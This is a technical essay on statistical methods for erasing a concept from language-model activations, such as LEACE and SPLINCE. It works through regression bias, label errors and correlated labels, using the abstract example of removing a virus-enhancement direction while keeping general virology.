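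Forecasting how an altered virus would behave is closer to a consequence of a text being about enhancement, so controlling for it can hide part of the hazard's effect. Similarly, a fire sets off an alarm by making smoke, and if a fume hood removes all the smoke, the alarm stays silent whether or not there is a fire. Adlakha and Kuo simulated ten million cases in which one variable raised an outcome by 0.35 directly and by another 0.13 through an intermediate variable. A plain regression gave the total of 0.48, but controlling for the intermediate variable gave only 0.35. A developer who made the same mistake could attribute more than a quarter of the hazard's effect to a protected label and leave that part in the model.

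A developer cannot tell from the data which kind of label they have. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* illustrates this with a diagram of three variables, in which reversing one arrow turns a common cause into an intermediate step but leaves every correlation and the statistical test unchanged. Someone who knows the subject must therefore sort the labels before the regression. If a person could learn a concept without learning anything about enhancement, that concept is a candidate for the retained list. A developer may still choose to protect a consequence, such as the ability to recognise dangerous research, but should know that this also protects part of the hazard's effect.

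Labels that depend on both the hazard and the rest of the activation are the most misleading. One example is whether the model refused to continue a text, since the refusal may come from the hazard or from something else in the text. Adlakha and Kuo illustrate the problem with scholarships awarded for either grades or athletic talent. Among scholarship holders, those with low grades tend to be good athletes, even if grades and talent are unrelated among students as a whole. By their formula, if two unrelated causes each correlate at 0.5 with their common result, controlling for the result produces a false coefficient of −0.33 between them. To avoid this, a developer should label the texts by their content, not by the model's behaviour.

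### What the residual means

Even with well-chosen controls, the part of the hazardous label that remains may no longer match the label's original meaning. In *The Perils of Partialling* (2006), Lynam, Hoyle and Newman analysed three measures of psychopathy and aggression in 696 prison inmates. They argue that the most important and least appreciated danger of partialling is that it is hard to know what a variable represents once the variance it shares with the others is removed. Two of the three revisited the subject with other colleagues in *The questionable practice of partialing to refine scores* (2023).

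The corpus of 1,000 texts shows how this could happen. The virology and hazardous labels correlate at ρ = 0.8, so the residual keeps 1 − ρ² = 36% of the hazardous label's variance and correlates with that label at only 0.6. If ρ were 0.95, the residual's correlation with the hazardous label would be 0.31. Half the weight in the estimate comes from comparing the 50 hazardous texts that lack the virology label with the 450 background texts. If those 50 texts all deal with laboratory technique, half of the "hazardous" direction describes laboratory technique.

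To check for this, the developer can sort the texts by the size of their residuals and ask subject experts to read those at both extremes, without seeing the labels, and describe how they differ. If the experts don't mention enhancement, the residual represents something else.

### Omitted variables in deep networks

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) extends the regression theory to networks that make predictions from images. One of its examples is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. If sex and misuse are correlated for social reasons, the network may learn to rate any male-looking brain as higher risk.

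Let X be the scan, C a covariate such as age or sex, and y the outcome. The model is

average of y given X and C = β₀ + f(X) + g(C)

where f and g can be any functions that average zero. Pfeuffer and colleagues proved that the best predictor trained on scans alone, apart from the constant β₀, is

f(X) + average of g(C) given X

The proof averages the model over all cases with the same scan. This leaves f(X) unchanged and replaces g(C) with its average for that scan. The result is the best prediction from the scan under squared error. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It vanishes if the scan and covariate are independent, or if the covariate has no effect of its own. The theorem also covers the earlier case of text labels. If y is an entry of the activation, X is the hazardous label and C is the virology label, the theorem gives the group-mean direction h + δb.

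Pfeuffer and colleagues call f(X) the direct effect of the scan and split it in two. The mediated part is the part of f(X) that the covariate predicts, such as the effect of brain changes that come with age, and the residual effect is the rest. Suppose the scan X and the covariate C are single standardized scores with a correlation of 0.8, and y = X + C plus noise. The direct effect is then X, the mediated part is 0.8C, and the residual effect is X − 0.8C. Whether to drop the mediated part depends on the purpose. It may contain real medical information, because brain changes that come with age can affect disease risk, but someone concerned with fairness might want to remove it.

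Many methods remove the covariate's influence after training by subtracting the part of the prediction that can be predicted from the covariate. In the example, a predictor trained without C learns 1.8X, and subtracting the part predictable from C gives 1.8(X − 0.8C). This result is uncorrelated with C, so it passes the obvious test, but it is 80% larger than the true residual effect because the subtraction doesn't correct the coefficient.

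With activations, the error affects the direction as well as the size. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, the regression on the hazardous label alone predicts a shift along (1, 0.8). Removing the part of that shift that virology predicts changes its size from text to text, but it still points along (1, 0.8), 39 degrees from h. Residualizing the activations before comparing the groups gave the right direction in the same corpus, so the order of the steps matters.

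Adversarial training, another common approach, penalises a network if its predictions reveal the covariate. This removes the omitted-variable bias, but the network must then approximate the residual effect from the scan alone. If X and C in the example are normally distributed, only a constant prediction reveals nothing about the covariate, so the network would learn nothing. Both approaches recover the residual effect when the covariate can be read exactly from the image, as with the marks doctors draw next to suspicious skin lesions.

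Pfeuffer and colleagues train a network without the covariate, freeze everything except the final linear layer, and refit that layer with the covariate as an extra predictor. The refitting must use different data from the training, so they divide the data into parts and rotate which parts they use for each step.

They tested this by identifying heavy drinkers from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They resampled the training data to create a link between drinking and age, which the test data did not have. The scores below give the probability that the method ranks a random heavy drinker above a random person who is not a heavy drinker.

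| Method | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No age link | 0.702 |
| Ordinary network | Age link | 0.614 |
| Age regressed out of the predictions | Age link | 0.614 |
| Age regressed out of the features, last layer refitted | Age link | 0.624 |
| Age erased from the features with LEACE, last layer refitted | Age link | 0.642 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced subsets | Age link | 0.672 |
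| Last layer refitted with age as a control | Age link | 0.686 |

The control variable recovered about four fifths of the loss and LEACE about a third. Balanced subsets did nearly as well as the control variable, but they required dividing age into groups, which becomes impractical with many covariates. The experiment measured prediction and did not directly test removing an ability, but it suggests that erasing virology from a network's features is a poor substitute for including virology in the regression that estimates the hazard.

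### Enough texts in which only the hazard varies

For a joint regression of activations on labels to recover h, five conditions must hold:

- The hazard varies among texts with the same retained concepts.
- No label is an exact combination of the others.
- Every relevant retained concept has a label.
- The labels are accurate.
- The effects of the concepts roughly add up.

The simplest check of the first condition is to cross-tabulate the hazardous label against each retained label. With many labels, it's better to regress the hazardous label on all the others and record R², the share of its variance that they explain. The variance of each estimated entry of h is then 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. This ratio is called the variance inflation factor. With a single retained label, R² is ρ².

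The next table shows how this affects the direction for 1,000 texts, half of them hazardous. It assumes that the noise is spread evenly over many entries and that its total variance is 25 times the squared length of h.

| Correlation ρ | Variance inflation | Equivalent number of texts with uncorrelated labels | Typical error in direction | Expected cosine between estimates from two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
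| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 18° | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 | 28° | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 98 | 45° | 0.33 |

The developer can measure the last column by splitting the corpus at random, estimating the direction in each half and computing the cosine c between the two estimates. The full-corpus estimate then has a cosine of about √(2c/(1 + c)) with the direction that an unlimited number of similar texts would give. For c = 0.64, that cosine is 0.88, which is an angle of 28 degrees. This test detects only noise. A missing concept or a biased labeller affects both halves equally, so the two estimates can be close to each other and still be wrong.

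Pfeuffer and colleagues found the same factor in a more general setting. When the inputs of a flexible model depend strongly on each other, which they call concurvity, errors in f and g can cancel, so the model can predict well while dividing the effect wrongly between the two. They proved that the mean squared error in the estimate of f is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's mean squared prediction error, excluding unavoidable noise, where ρ is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of C. For two yes-or-no labels, ρ is the size of their ordinary correlation.

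This result is a reason to regress activations on labels rather than train a classifier on activations with virology as a control. Any reader can tell whether a text contains virology, and the activations probably encode this almost perfectly, so ρ would be close to 1 for the classifier. In Pfeuffer and colleagues' simulations, the direct effect became harder to recover as the image encoded more of the covariate, and impossible to recover once the image encoded it completely. For a regression of activations on labels, the only correlation that matters is the one between the labels, which is 0.8 in the corpus.

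A high inflation factor is not a reason to drop a retained label. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) shows that adding a control also reduces the variance of the estimate by explaining part of the outcome. If virology explained 80% of the otherwise unexplained variance in an entry, the combined factor at ρ = 0.8 would be about 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, so the estimate would be more precise with the control than without it.

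A better remedy is to add texts in which the labels disagree. Adding 50 hazardous texts without virology and 50 virology texts without the hazard would increase the corpus by 10% but the information about h by 82%. Adding 100 texts in the original proportions instead would increase that information by only 10%.

### Labels that are too close to the hazard

If every hazardous text has the virology label and no other text has it, the two labels are identical and the regression can recover only the sum h + b. A less obvious case is when several labels always sum to another, as "viral biology", "bacterial biology" and "other biology" may sum to "biology". The developer can find both cases by regressing each label on the others and looking for an R² of 1. A ridge penalty hides the problem, because with two identical labels and a small penalty the regression assigns about (h + b)/2 to each without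 a warning.

A retained label can also absorb part of the hazard without matching it exactly, as with the earlier label for how a virus spreads. Upman and colleagues observed something comparable in their image generator. They call the concepts to be kept anchors and compute the direction to remove as

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where t is the target's direction, B holds the vectors of the M anchors in its rows and γ is a positive number. This reduces the weight of any part of t that lies along directions in which the anchors are strong. A very large γ gives t itself, and a γ near zero gives the part of t at right angles to all the anchors. Unlike a joint regression, the formula does not use how often concepts occur together.

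In a smaller experiment on erasing Bruce Lee, the match score was 17.19 with anchors chosen to be separate from the target and 22.88 with anchors related to it. A higher score means weaker erasure. The related anchors didn't improve protection either, since the distance for Tom Cruise's pictures increased from 6.53 to 9.98. Upman and colleagues attribute this to the protected space absorbing the direction specific to the target.

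Related anchors weakened the erasure but did not block it. The erasure failed almost completely only when γ was too small. With the separate anchors, lowering γ from 0.20 to 0.10 raised the score from 17.19 to 30.01, close to the unedited model's score. The pictures of Tom Cruise changed very little at γ = 0.10, so a developer who looked only at the retained concepts would have thought that setting excellent.

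### Concepts without a label

Each unlabelled benign concept adds its direction to the estimate, multiplied by its residual slope, which is its slope on the hazard with the labelled concepts held fixed. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise this bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". Even at a residual slope of 0.3, projecting out the estimate removes 0.3²/(1 + 0.3²), or 8%, of the concept's squared length if its direction is at right angles to h and equally long. The loss rises to 45% if the direction is three times as long as h.

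Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey in Darfur, where people physically harmed in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes towards peace. Living in the centre of a village could explain this difference if people there were more likely to be harmed and also had different attitudes. If the harmed were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the attitude score by about 0.4 to explain the whole difference, which seems implausible in small and fairly uniform villages.

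They also express the bias through shares of variance, which allows for several omitted variables acting together. For a hidden concept U and one entry y of the activation,

size of bias = √( R²(y,U) × R²(Z,U) / (1 − R²(Z,U)) ) × s(y)/s(Z)

R²(Z,U) is the share of the remaining variance in the hazardous label Z that U explains after Z is regressed on the retained labels. R²(y,U) is the same share for the activation y after y is regressed on the retained labels and Z. The standard deviations of the residuals of y and Z from these regressions, before U is added, are s(y) and s(Z).

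Their robustness value is the share of both that U would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. It equals ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f is the coefficient's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, with a noise variance of 0.25, f² for the first entry of h is 0.36 and the robustness value is 45%. A hidden concept that explained less than 45% of both could not reduce that entry to zero.

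That is reassuring about whether the network represents the hazard, but the projection can still damage benign concepts. Suppose half the texts contain a hidden concept that virology does not predict, and its residual slope is 0.3. The hidden concept explains only about 3% of the remaining variance in the hazardous label. That is far too little to cancel the hazard, but the projection still removes 8% of the hidden concept's squared length.

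When the strength of a hidden concept is unknown, Cinelli and Hazlett suggest bounding it by comparison with a known one. For example, an expert might argue that no omitted concept is as closely tied to the hazard as laboratory technique is. Cinelli and Hazlett derive formal bounds for such claims and warn that informal comparisons with raw statistics can mislead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier sensitivity methods can give wrong conclusions when the controls are correlated with the omitted variables. Such correlation is likely in text, where technical vocabulary, formal style and subject matter occur together.

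A developer can also search for missing concepts directly, for example by scoring harmless texts along the estimated hazardous direction and reading the highest-scoring ones. If these texts share a theme, such as laboratory safety, that theme probably needs a label. Labelling a few hundred texts for the theme is enough to roughly estimate its residual slope.

### Errors in the labels

Controlling for an inaccurate label removes only part of the bias. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates 120 summer days on which heat increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49, and the correlation vanishes after controlling for recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a correlation of 0.33. The ratings have a reliability of 0.4, meaning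 that true differences in heat account for 40% of their variance.

More data makes the false conclusion more likely. For a reliability of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false positive rate of 12% with 30 observations and fairly strong correlations, and 76% with 30,000 observations, even though the correlations were much weaker. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of an effect that comes from the faulty control.

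The size of the error in a hazardous direction is easy to derive. Let the hazard and the true amount of virology be standardized scores with correlation ρ. Suppose the developer has a virology score of reliability r, with random error unrelated to anything else. The best prediction of the hazard from this score leaves a residual with variance 1 − rρ² and a covariance of ρ(1 − r) with true virology. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

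estimated direction = h + b × ρ(1 − r)/(1 − rρ²)

The last column of the table assumes that h and b are at right angles and equally long.

| Correlation ρ | Reliability r | Share of b in the estimate | b's squared length lost on projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 9.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 32% |

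Even a low error rate in yes-or-no labels can weaken the correction considerably. If a human or machine labeller gets 10% of the virology labels wrong at random, and the label applies to half the texts, its reliability in this formula is only (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, the estimate would then contain 0.49b, and projecting it out would remove 19% of b's squared length. The labelling errors would therefore undo about three fifths of the correction from 0.8b to zero.

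Pfeuffer and colleagues found the same pattern in their image simulations. As they replaced more of a covariate with noise, the bias settled at levels between those with perfect control and with no control, and more data did not reduce it.

Errors in the hazardous label do less harm to the direction than errors in the virology label. The part of the hazardous label that the virology label does not predict is uncorrelated with virology by construction, so errors in the hazardous label cannot bring b into the estimate. Random errors only shorten h, though this makes the direction more sensitive to noise. A developer who can check only some labels should therefore start with the retained labels most closely correlated with the hazard.

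Experts can relabel a random sample to measure the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the concept applies to half the texts, every covariance between the label and another variable shrinks to 0.8 times its true value. Dividing those covariances by 0.8 before running the regression removes the bias. The correction fails if the errors are systematic, for example if a labeller tends to label any dangerous text as virology. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error along with the effects.

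### Effects that do not add up

Suppose the additive model is wrong, and in a layer with three neurons the hazard shifts virology texts by (1, 0, 1) and other texts by (1, 0, 0). In the corpus of 1,000 texts, the regression weights both groups equally and estimates the shift as (1, 0, 0.5), which is wrong for both groups.

The developer can check this by estimating the hazardous direction twice, once from texts with the virology label and once from texts without it. The two estimates will differ somewhat because of noise. In this corpus, each group contains as much information about the hazard as a random half of the texts, so the cosine between the two estimates should be about the same as the cosine between estimates from random halves. If it is much lower, the effects of the two labels are not additive, or the hazardous label means different things in the two groups. The developer can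 then add a label for the combination of hazard and virology, or use only the estimate from virology texts, which contain most of the hazardous material. That estimate would have only 50 ordinary virology texts for comparison, so the developer should collect more of them.

Graded concepts need a similar check. A text can contain anything from a passing mention of viruses to a full technical treatment, and the activations may not change in proportion. In one simulation, Pfeuffer and colleagues gave the covariate a wave-shaped effect but controlled for it with a straight line. The bias in the image effect grew with the amount of training data, because the network became better at learning the uncontrolled part from the image. Controlling for the covariate with a flexible curve removed the problem. The developer could replace a single virology score with separate labels for several levels and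 check whether the hazardous direction changes.

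## Choosing the projection and knowing what it guarantees

There is more than one way to remove an estimated direction. The developer has to choose which vector to subtract from each activation and how to set the amount. All but one of the erasers in this section have the form

Px = x − (q·x) v, where q·v = 1

The eraser P subtracts (q·x)v from an activation x, where q·x is the score. The condition q·v = 1 makes Pv = 0, so P removes whatever v contributed to the activation. If q is parallel to v, this is the orthogonal projection of the earlier examples. Otherwise the projection is oblique, meaning that v isn't perpendicular to the subspace P projects onto. In practice the developer subtracts the corpus average from x first and adds it back afterward, so that the average activation doesn't change.

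The choice of v determines what the eraser guarantees. The choice of q determines what else it damages.

### Projecting out the partial direction

The simplest eraser for the narrow target projects out the partial direction β, with v = β and q = β/(β·β). It moves each activation to the nearest point that has no component along β. It needs the hazardous label and every retained label for each text in the fitting corpus, but once fitted it can run on any new prompt without labels.

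If the additive model holds, the projection guarantees that enhancement texts and ordinary virology texts with the same retained concepts have the same average activation. This is because projecting the activations applies the same projection to their regression coefficients, so a joint regression on the edited activations gives the hazardous label a coefficient of Pβ = 0.

An orthogonal projection still damages virology when b and h overlap. In the example with b = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), it removed a fifth of the virology signal. A slanted projection avoids this loss by keeping v = h but setting q = (0, 1.25), so that q·h = 1 and q·b = 0. The ordinary virology text at (1, 0) scores 0 and does not move. The enhancement text at (1.6, 0.8) scores 1, loses one whole h and also lands at (1, 0), which removes the hazard and leaves the virology signal intact. This q contains the weights of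 the best probe for the same pair of concepts, so weights that make a poor vector to subtract can still make a good score.

With many retained concepts, the developer requires q·b = 0 for every retained direction b and picks the q whose score varies least over the corpus. No such q exists if h is a combination of the retained directions. If h is close to such a combination, q must be very long. When h and a single retained direction b both have length one, the shortest q has length 1.25 if their cosine is 0.6 and 3.2 if it is 0.95. At a cosine of 0.95, an unrelated feature that lies along q makes the projection subtract a vector 3.2 times the feature's size. Errors in the estimates of b and h also grow by about this factor, so a slanted projection suits directions that the developer has estimated well.

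### Linear guardedness and the group-mean direction

For the broad target, the traditional tool is mean projection, which orthogonally projects out the group-mean direction, with v = d and q = d/(d·d). It needs only the hazardous label, and again only for fitting. Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) projects out the main directions of the covariance between activations and labels. For a single yes-or-no label, that covariance is d times the label's variance, so SAL is the same as mean projection.

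Both methods achieve linear guardedness, which *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines as no linear predictor of the label having a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The definition covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses for probes. The paper proves that activations guard a label exactly when every class has the same average activation, or equivalently when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

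In one half of the proof, hazardous and other texts have the same average activation. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the average activation, so it is the same for both groups. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, so the predictor does no better than one that gives that single prediction to every text. In the other half, the averages differ, and adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy.

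A linear eraser therefore guards the hazardous label if and only if Pd = 0. This is a weak requirement, since any q with q·d = 1 satisfies it. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, projects out the probe's weights and repeats until new probes fail. It can remove many directions when one would have been enough. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) turns to mean projection and LEACE because iterative projection also introduces random changes.

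*Linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, when the edited activations guard a binary concept, a log-linear classifier trained on them to predict a different binary label cannot recover that concept. The guarantee does not extend to non-linear predictors.

The guarantee also holds exactly only for the texts used to fit the eraser. With 1,000 texts and the noise level from the earlier table on correlated labels, the estimated d will typically be about 14 degrees off. After an orthogonal projection, the group averages of new texts will still differ by about a quarter of the original amount. A developer should therefore train and test probes on texts not used to fit the eraser. On the fitting texts, projection leaves artificial patterns. Johansson, in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that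 each example tends to end up near examples with the opposite label, which sometimes makes it possible to reconstruct the labels.

### LEACE and Oracle LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also sets v = d but chooses q to keep the edit small. The eraser changes an activation by (q·x)d, so its mean squared change is the squared length of d times the variance of the score. The best score is therefore the one that varies least while still satisfying q·d = 1. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the solution is

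q = Σ⁻¹d / (d·Σ⁻¹d)

These are the rescaled weights of a least-squares probe for the hazard. LEACE subtracts the group-mean direction, using the probe to set the amount. Like mean projection, it needs the hazard label only for fitting.

For concepts with more than two values, Belrose and colleagues describe the same operation in three steps. They first whiten the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions with no two entries correlated. They then find the part of each activation in the subspace responsible for the correlation with the labels. Finally, they reverse the whitening of that part and subtract it from the original activation. They also prove that LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine eraser that achieves guardedness, for any inner product used to measure distance. A slanted projection can move the activations less on average than an orthogonal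 one because it can account for how they are spread out. Earlier work had assumed that orthogonal projections were best because an orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace.

LEACE's advantage over mean projection depends on that spread. In the corpus of 1,000 texts with h = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and a correlation of 0.8 between the labels, adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to each neuron gives a mean squared change of 0.69 for LEACE and 0.70 for mean projection. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the difference can be larger. But LEACE has to estimate Σ, which contains about 3.3 million distinct numbers when the activations have 2,560 entries. With only 1,000 texts, mean projection is safer, because the probe can fit the labels perfectly by using noise and its scores on new texts will be unreliable.

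Even with unlimited data, LEACE's guarantee covers only one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply it to every layer in sequence, a method they call concept scrubbing, and have used this to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

Oracle LEACE replaces the score with the true label of each text:

x′ = x − (Z − average of Z) d

If half the texts are hazardous, it subtracts half of d from the activations of each hazardous text and adds half of d to those of each of the others. EleutherAI proves that this is the smallest change that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the label. The edited activations equal the residuals from a least-squares regression of the original activations on Z, plus the average activation.

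The proof treats each entry of the activation separately. Each entry, minus its average, equals f + r, where f is the part that Z predicts and r is the residual. Any acceptable replacement x′ must be uncorrelated with Z, and r is too, so x′ − r is uncorrelated with Z and therefore with f. The change is x′ − (f + r) = (x′ − r) − f, so its mean square is the mean square of x′ − r plus the mean square of f. Since the mean square of f is fixed, the mean square of the change is smallest when x′ = r.

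This regression partials the hazardous label out of the activations, whereas the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell calculation partialled the virology label out of the hazardous label, so the two operations have different targets. In the corpus, oracle LEACE subtracts multiples of h + 0.8b, which makes it an eraser for the broad target. A developer with the narrow target can use the same formula with β in place of d. Each activation then becomes what the additive model would give if every text had the same amount of hazard.

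In the noisy version of the corpus, the mean squared change is 0.41 for Oracle LEACE and 0.69 for LEACE, because the true label contains no noise. But Oracle LEACE needs that label for every text it edits. This makes it pointless for a deployed model, since a developer who knew which prompts were hazardous could refuse them. EleutherAI also warns that because the edit depends on the label, it can leave traces of the label that a non-linear model can learn. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't add information about the label because it computes its output from the activation alone. EleutherAI suggests keeping Oracle LEACE for frozen models, which can't adapt to the traces.

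### What linear guardedness costs when the labels are correlated

Mean projection, LEACE and any other linear eraser that guards the hazardous label must satisfy Pd = 0. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, d = h + 0.8b. The next step does not come from the papers on these erasers, but it takes one line:

P(h + 0.8b) = 0, so Ph = −0.8 Pb

Pb is the effect that virology still has after the edit, and Ph is the effect that the hazard still has among texts with the same virology label. **A guarded eraser that keeps any of the benign effect also leaves a hazard effect at fixed R, pointing the opposite way.** This is because the edit must give hazardous texts and the others the same average. The virology label applies to 90% of hazardous texts and 10% of the others, so the remaining virology effect raises the hazardous average by 0.8Pb relative to the others. The remaining hazard effect must cancel that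 difference, so Ph = −0.8Pb.

Removing h alone leaves b intact, but whether a text is about virology still predicts whether it is hazardous. In the noise-free corpus, guessing that every virology text is hazardous and every other text is not is correct for 900 of the 1,000 texts.

Guardedness does not necessarily prevent that guess either. After any guarded edit of the noise-free corpus, the activations depend on the labels only through R − 0.8Z, which multiplies Pb. Relative to its average, this quantity is 0.1 for enhancement texts with virology, −0.9 for hazardous texts without virology, 0.9 for ordinary virology and −0.1 for background texts. Hazardous and harmless texts both average zero, so the label is linearly guarded, but calling every text above zero hazardous is again right 90% of the time. A probe trained with squared error or cross-entropy won't find this rule, because the 100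 texts that break it lie nine times as far from zero as the 900 that follow it. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. "No linear classifier beats chance" is therefore only a loose description of guardedness, and a developer who cares about accuracy should test different thresholds directly.

Noise makes the two kinds of eraser easier to tell apart. With normally distributed noise of variance 0.25 in each neuron, the best linear classifiers reach these accuracies:

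| Edit | Hazardous texts against all others | Enhancement against ordinary virology, in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 84% |
| Remove h alone | 77% | 50% |
| Remove the group-mean direction, by any of the guarded projections | 51% | 73% |

Each edit succeeds on one test and fails the other. A developer who checked only whether a probe could find hazardous texts in the whole corpus would prefer the guarded eraser, although it leaves much of the difference between enhancement and ordinary virology in place. A linear eraser would have to remove b as well as h to get both columns down to 50%.

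How much this conflict matters depends on which texts the model will process. The conflict disappears if virology is equally common among hazardous and other texts, because d then equals h. An eraser fitted to one mixture of texts stops guarding the label when the mixture changes. For example, prompts from users of a virology assistant would all involve virology, and among them the guarded eraser leaves a hazard effect of −0.8Pb. The effect of removing h alone doesn't depend on the mixture, as long as the additive model holds.

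### SPLINCE and its amplification

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation), an eraser that removes one concept while protecting another. The paper's first version called it SPLICE. SPLINCE gives the edited activations zero covariance with the hazardous label and leaves their covariance with the retained label unchanged. Among all linear maps that do both, it makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

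Let g be the group-mean direction for virology. The constraints are then Pd = 0 and Pg = g. For two yes-or-no labels, SPLINCE is a projection with v = d, as LEACE is, but with a different score:

q ∝ Σ⁻¹(d − λg), where λ = (g·Σ⁻¹d)/(g·Σ⁻¹g)

The developer then scales q so that q·d = 1. The choice of λ makes q·g = 0, so the score, and therefore whatever SPLINCE subtracts, is uncorrelated with the virology label. SPLINCE needs both labels only for fitting, and it has a solution unless d and g are parallel.

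In the corpus, g = b + 0.8h, by the same omitted-variable formula that gives d = h + 0.8b. Putting Ph = −0.8Pb into the second constraint gives

Pb − 0.64 Pb = b + 0.8h

so Pb = (b + 0.8h)/0.36 = (2.22, 2.78), and Ph = −0.8Pb = (−1.78, −2.22). The hazard effect among texts with the same virology label is now 2.8 times as long as it was before removal.

The next table compares the fixed projections on the noisy corpus. The total variance of the activations before the edit is 1.00.

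| Eraser | Virology effect Pb | Hazard effect at fixed R, Ph | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial direction, orthogonal | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Mean projection or SAL | (−0.49, 0.61) | (0.39, −0.49) | 0.70 |
| LEACE | (−0.40, 0.68) | (0.32, −0.54) | 0.69 |
| SPLINCE | (2.22, 2.78) | (−1.78, −2.22) | 6.33 |

The amplification arises because most of the covariance between the activations and the virology label came from texts in which hazard and virology occur together. Once the activations are uncorrelated with the hazard label, that covariance can come only from the part of the virology label that the hazard label does not predict. This part has 36% of the virology label's variance, so its effect has to grow by a factor of 1/0.36, or 2.8. For two labels with equal variances and correlation ρ, the factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is the variance inflation factor from the joint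 regression. It is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 10.3 at 0.95.

SPLINCE also preserves an unwanted covariance between the first neuron and the virology label. In the original activations, that neuron responds only to the hazard, but it covaries positively with the label because most virology texts in the corpus are hazardous. To keep that covariance, SPLINCE has to make the first neuron respond to virology itself. In the noise-free corpus, it moves an ordinary virology text from (0, 1) to (2.5, 3.0) and an enhancement text that also covers virology from (1, 1) to (0.72, 0.78). If a later layer uses the first neuron as a hazard signal, that signal is now far stronger for the benign text than for the enhancement text.

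The developer can avoid this by changing the second constraint from Pg = g to Pb = b, where b is virology's partial direction from the joint regression. The eraser then guards the hazardous label, leaves the virology effect unchanged and gives Ph = −0.8b. The conflict with guardedness remains, but the eraser no longer amplifies anything.

### When the choice of score makes no difference

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all send exactly the multiples of d to zero, so they have the same kernel (the set of vectors a projection sends to zero). Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections with the same kernel give identical predictions if someone refits a linear classifier without regularization on the edited activations.

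Let P₁ and P₂ be two such projections. The vector that P₁ subtracts from x lies in the kernel of both, so P₂P₁x = P₂x. P₂ therefore maps P₁x to P₂x, and P₁ maps it back. For any classifier on one set of activations, there is a classifier on the other that gives the same outputs.

A better score therefore offers no extra protection against someone who can retrain a linear layer on top of the edited activations. Nor can a developer use an unregularized probe to find out which of the three erasers does the least damage. The choice of eraser matters when regularization penalizes large weights, because recovering a weakened signal takes larger weights. It matters most when later layers stay frozen, as they do when a developer edits the activations of a finished language model. Frozen layers can't adjust to the edit, so any rotation or shrinkage of the virology signal affects the output directly.

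Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case on language models, including Llama 2 7B. They applied each eraser to the last layer to remove gender stereotypes, such as associating "nurse" with women, while keeping factual information about gender, such as associating "queen" with women. They then measured how strongly the model's predictions followed each kind of association, using exponentiated regression coefficients, where 1 means no association.

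| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three erasers removed the same direction and were about equally good at removing the stereotype, but they differed greatly in how much factual information they kept. SAL lost much more of it than LEACE did, so the choice of score matters in a frozen model.

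SPLINCE raised the factual coefficient well above its original value. That may be useful when the aim is to answer questions about gender correctly, but it does not preserve the model's original behavior. The increase is in the direction expected from the amplification in the two-concept example. The stereotype coefficients are also slightly below 1 for every eraser, so the association has reversed a little. Guardedness would produce this too if stereotypes and factual gender are positively correlated, although an effect this small could have other causes.

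In other experiments, Holstege and colleagues removed gender from representations of online biographies while trying to keep a person's occupation predictable. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and SAL increased with the correlation between gender and occupation. On Winobias, a test of whether a model can identify the person a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE gained most on sentences that go against occupational stereotypes. It did less well on images than on text, though it erased smiles from photographs of faces while preserving glasses.

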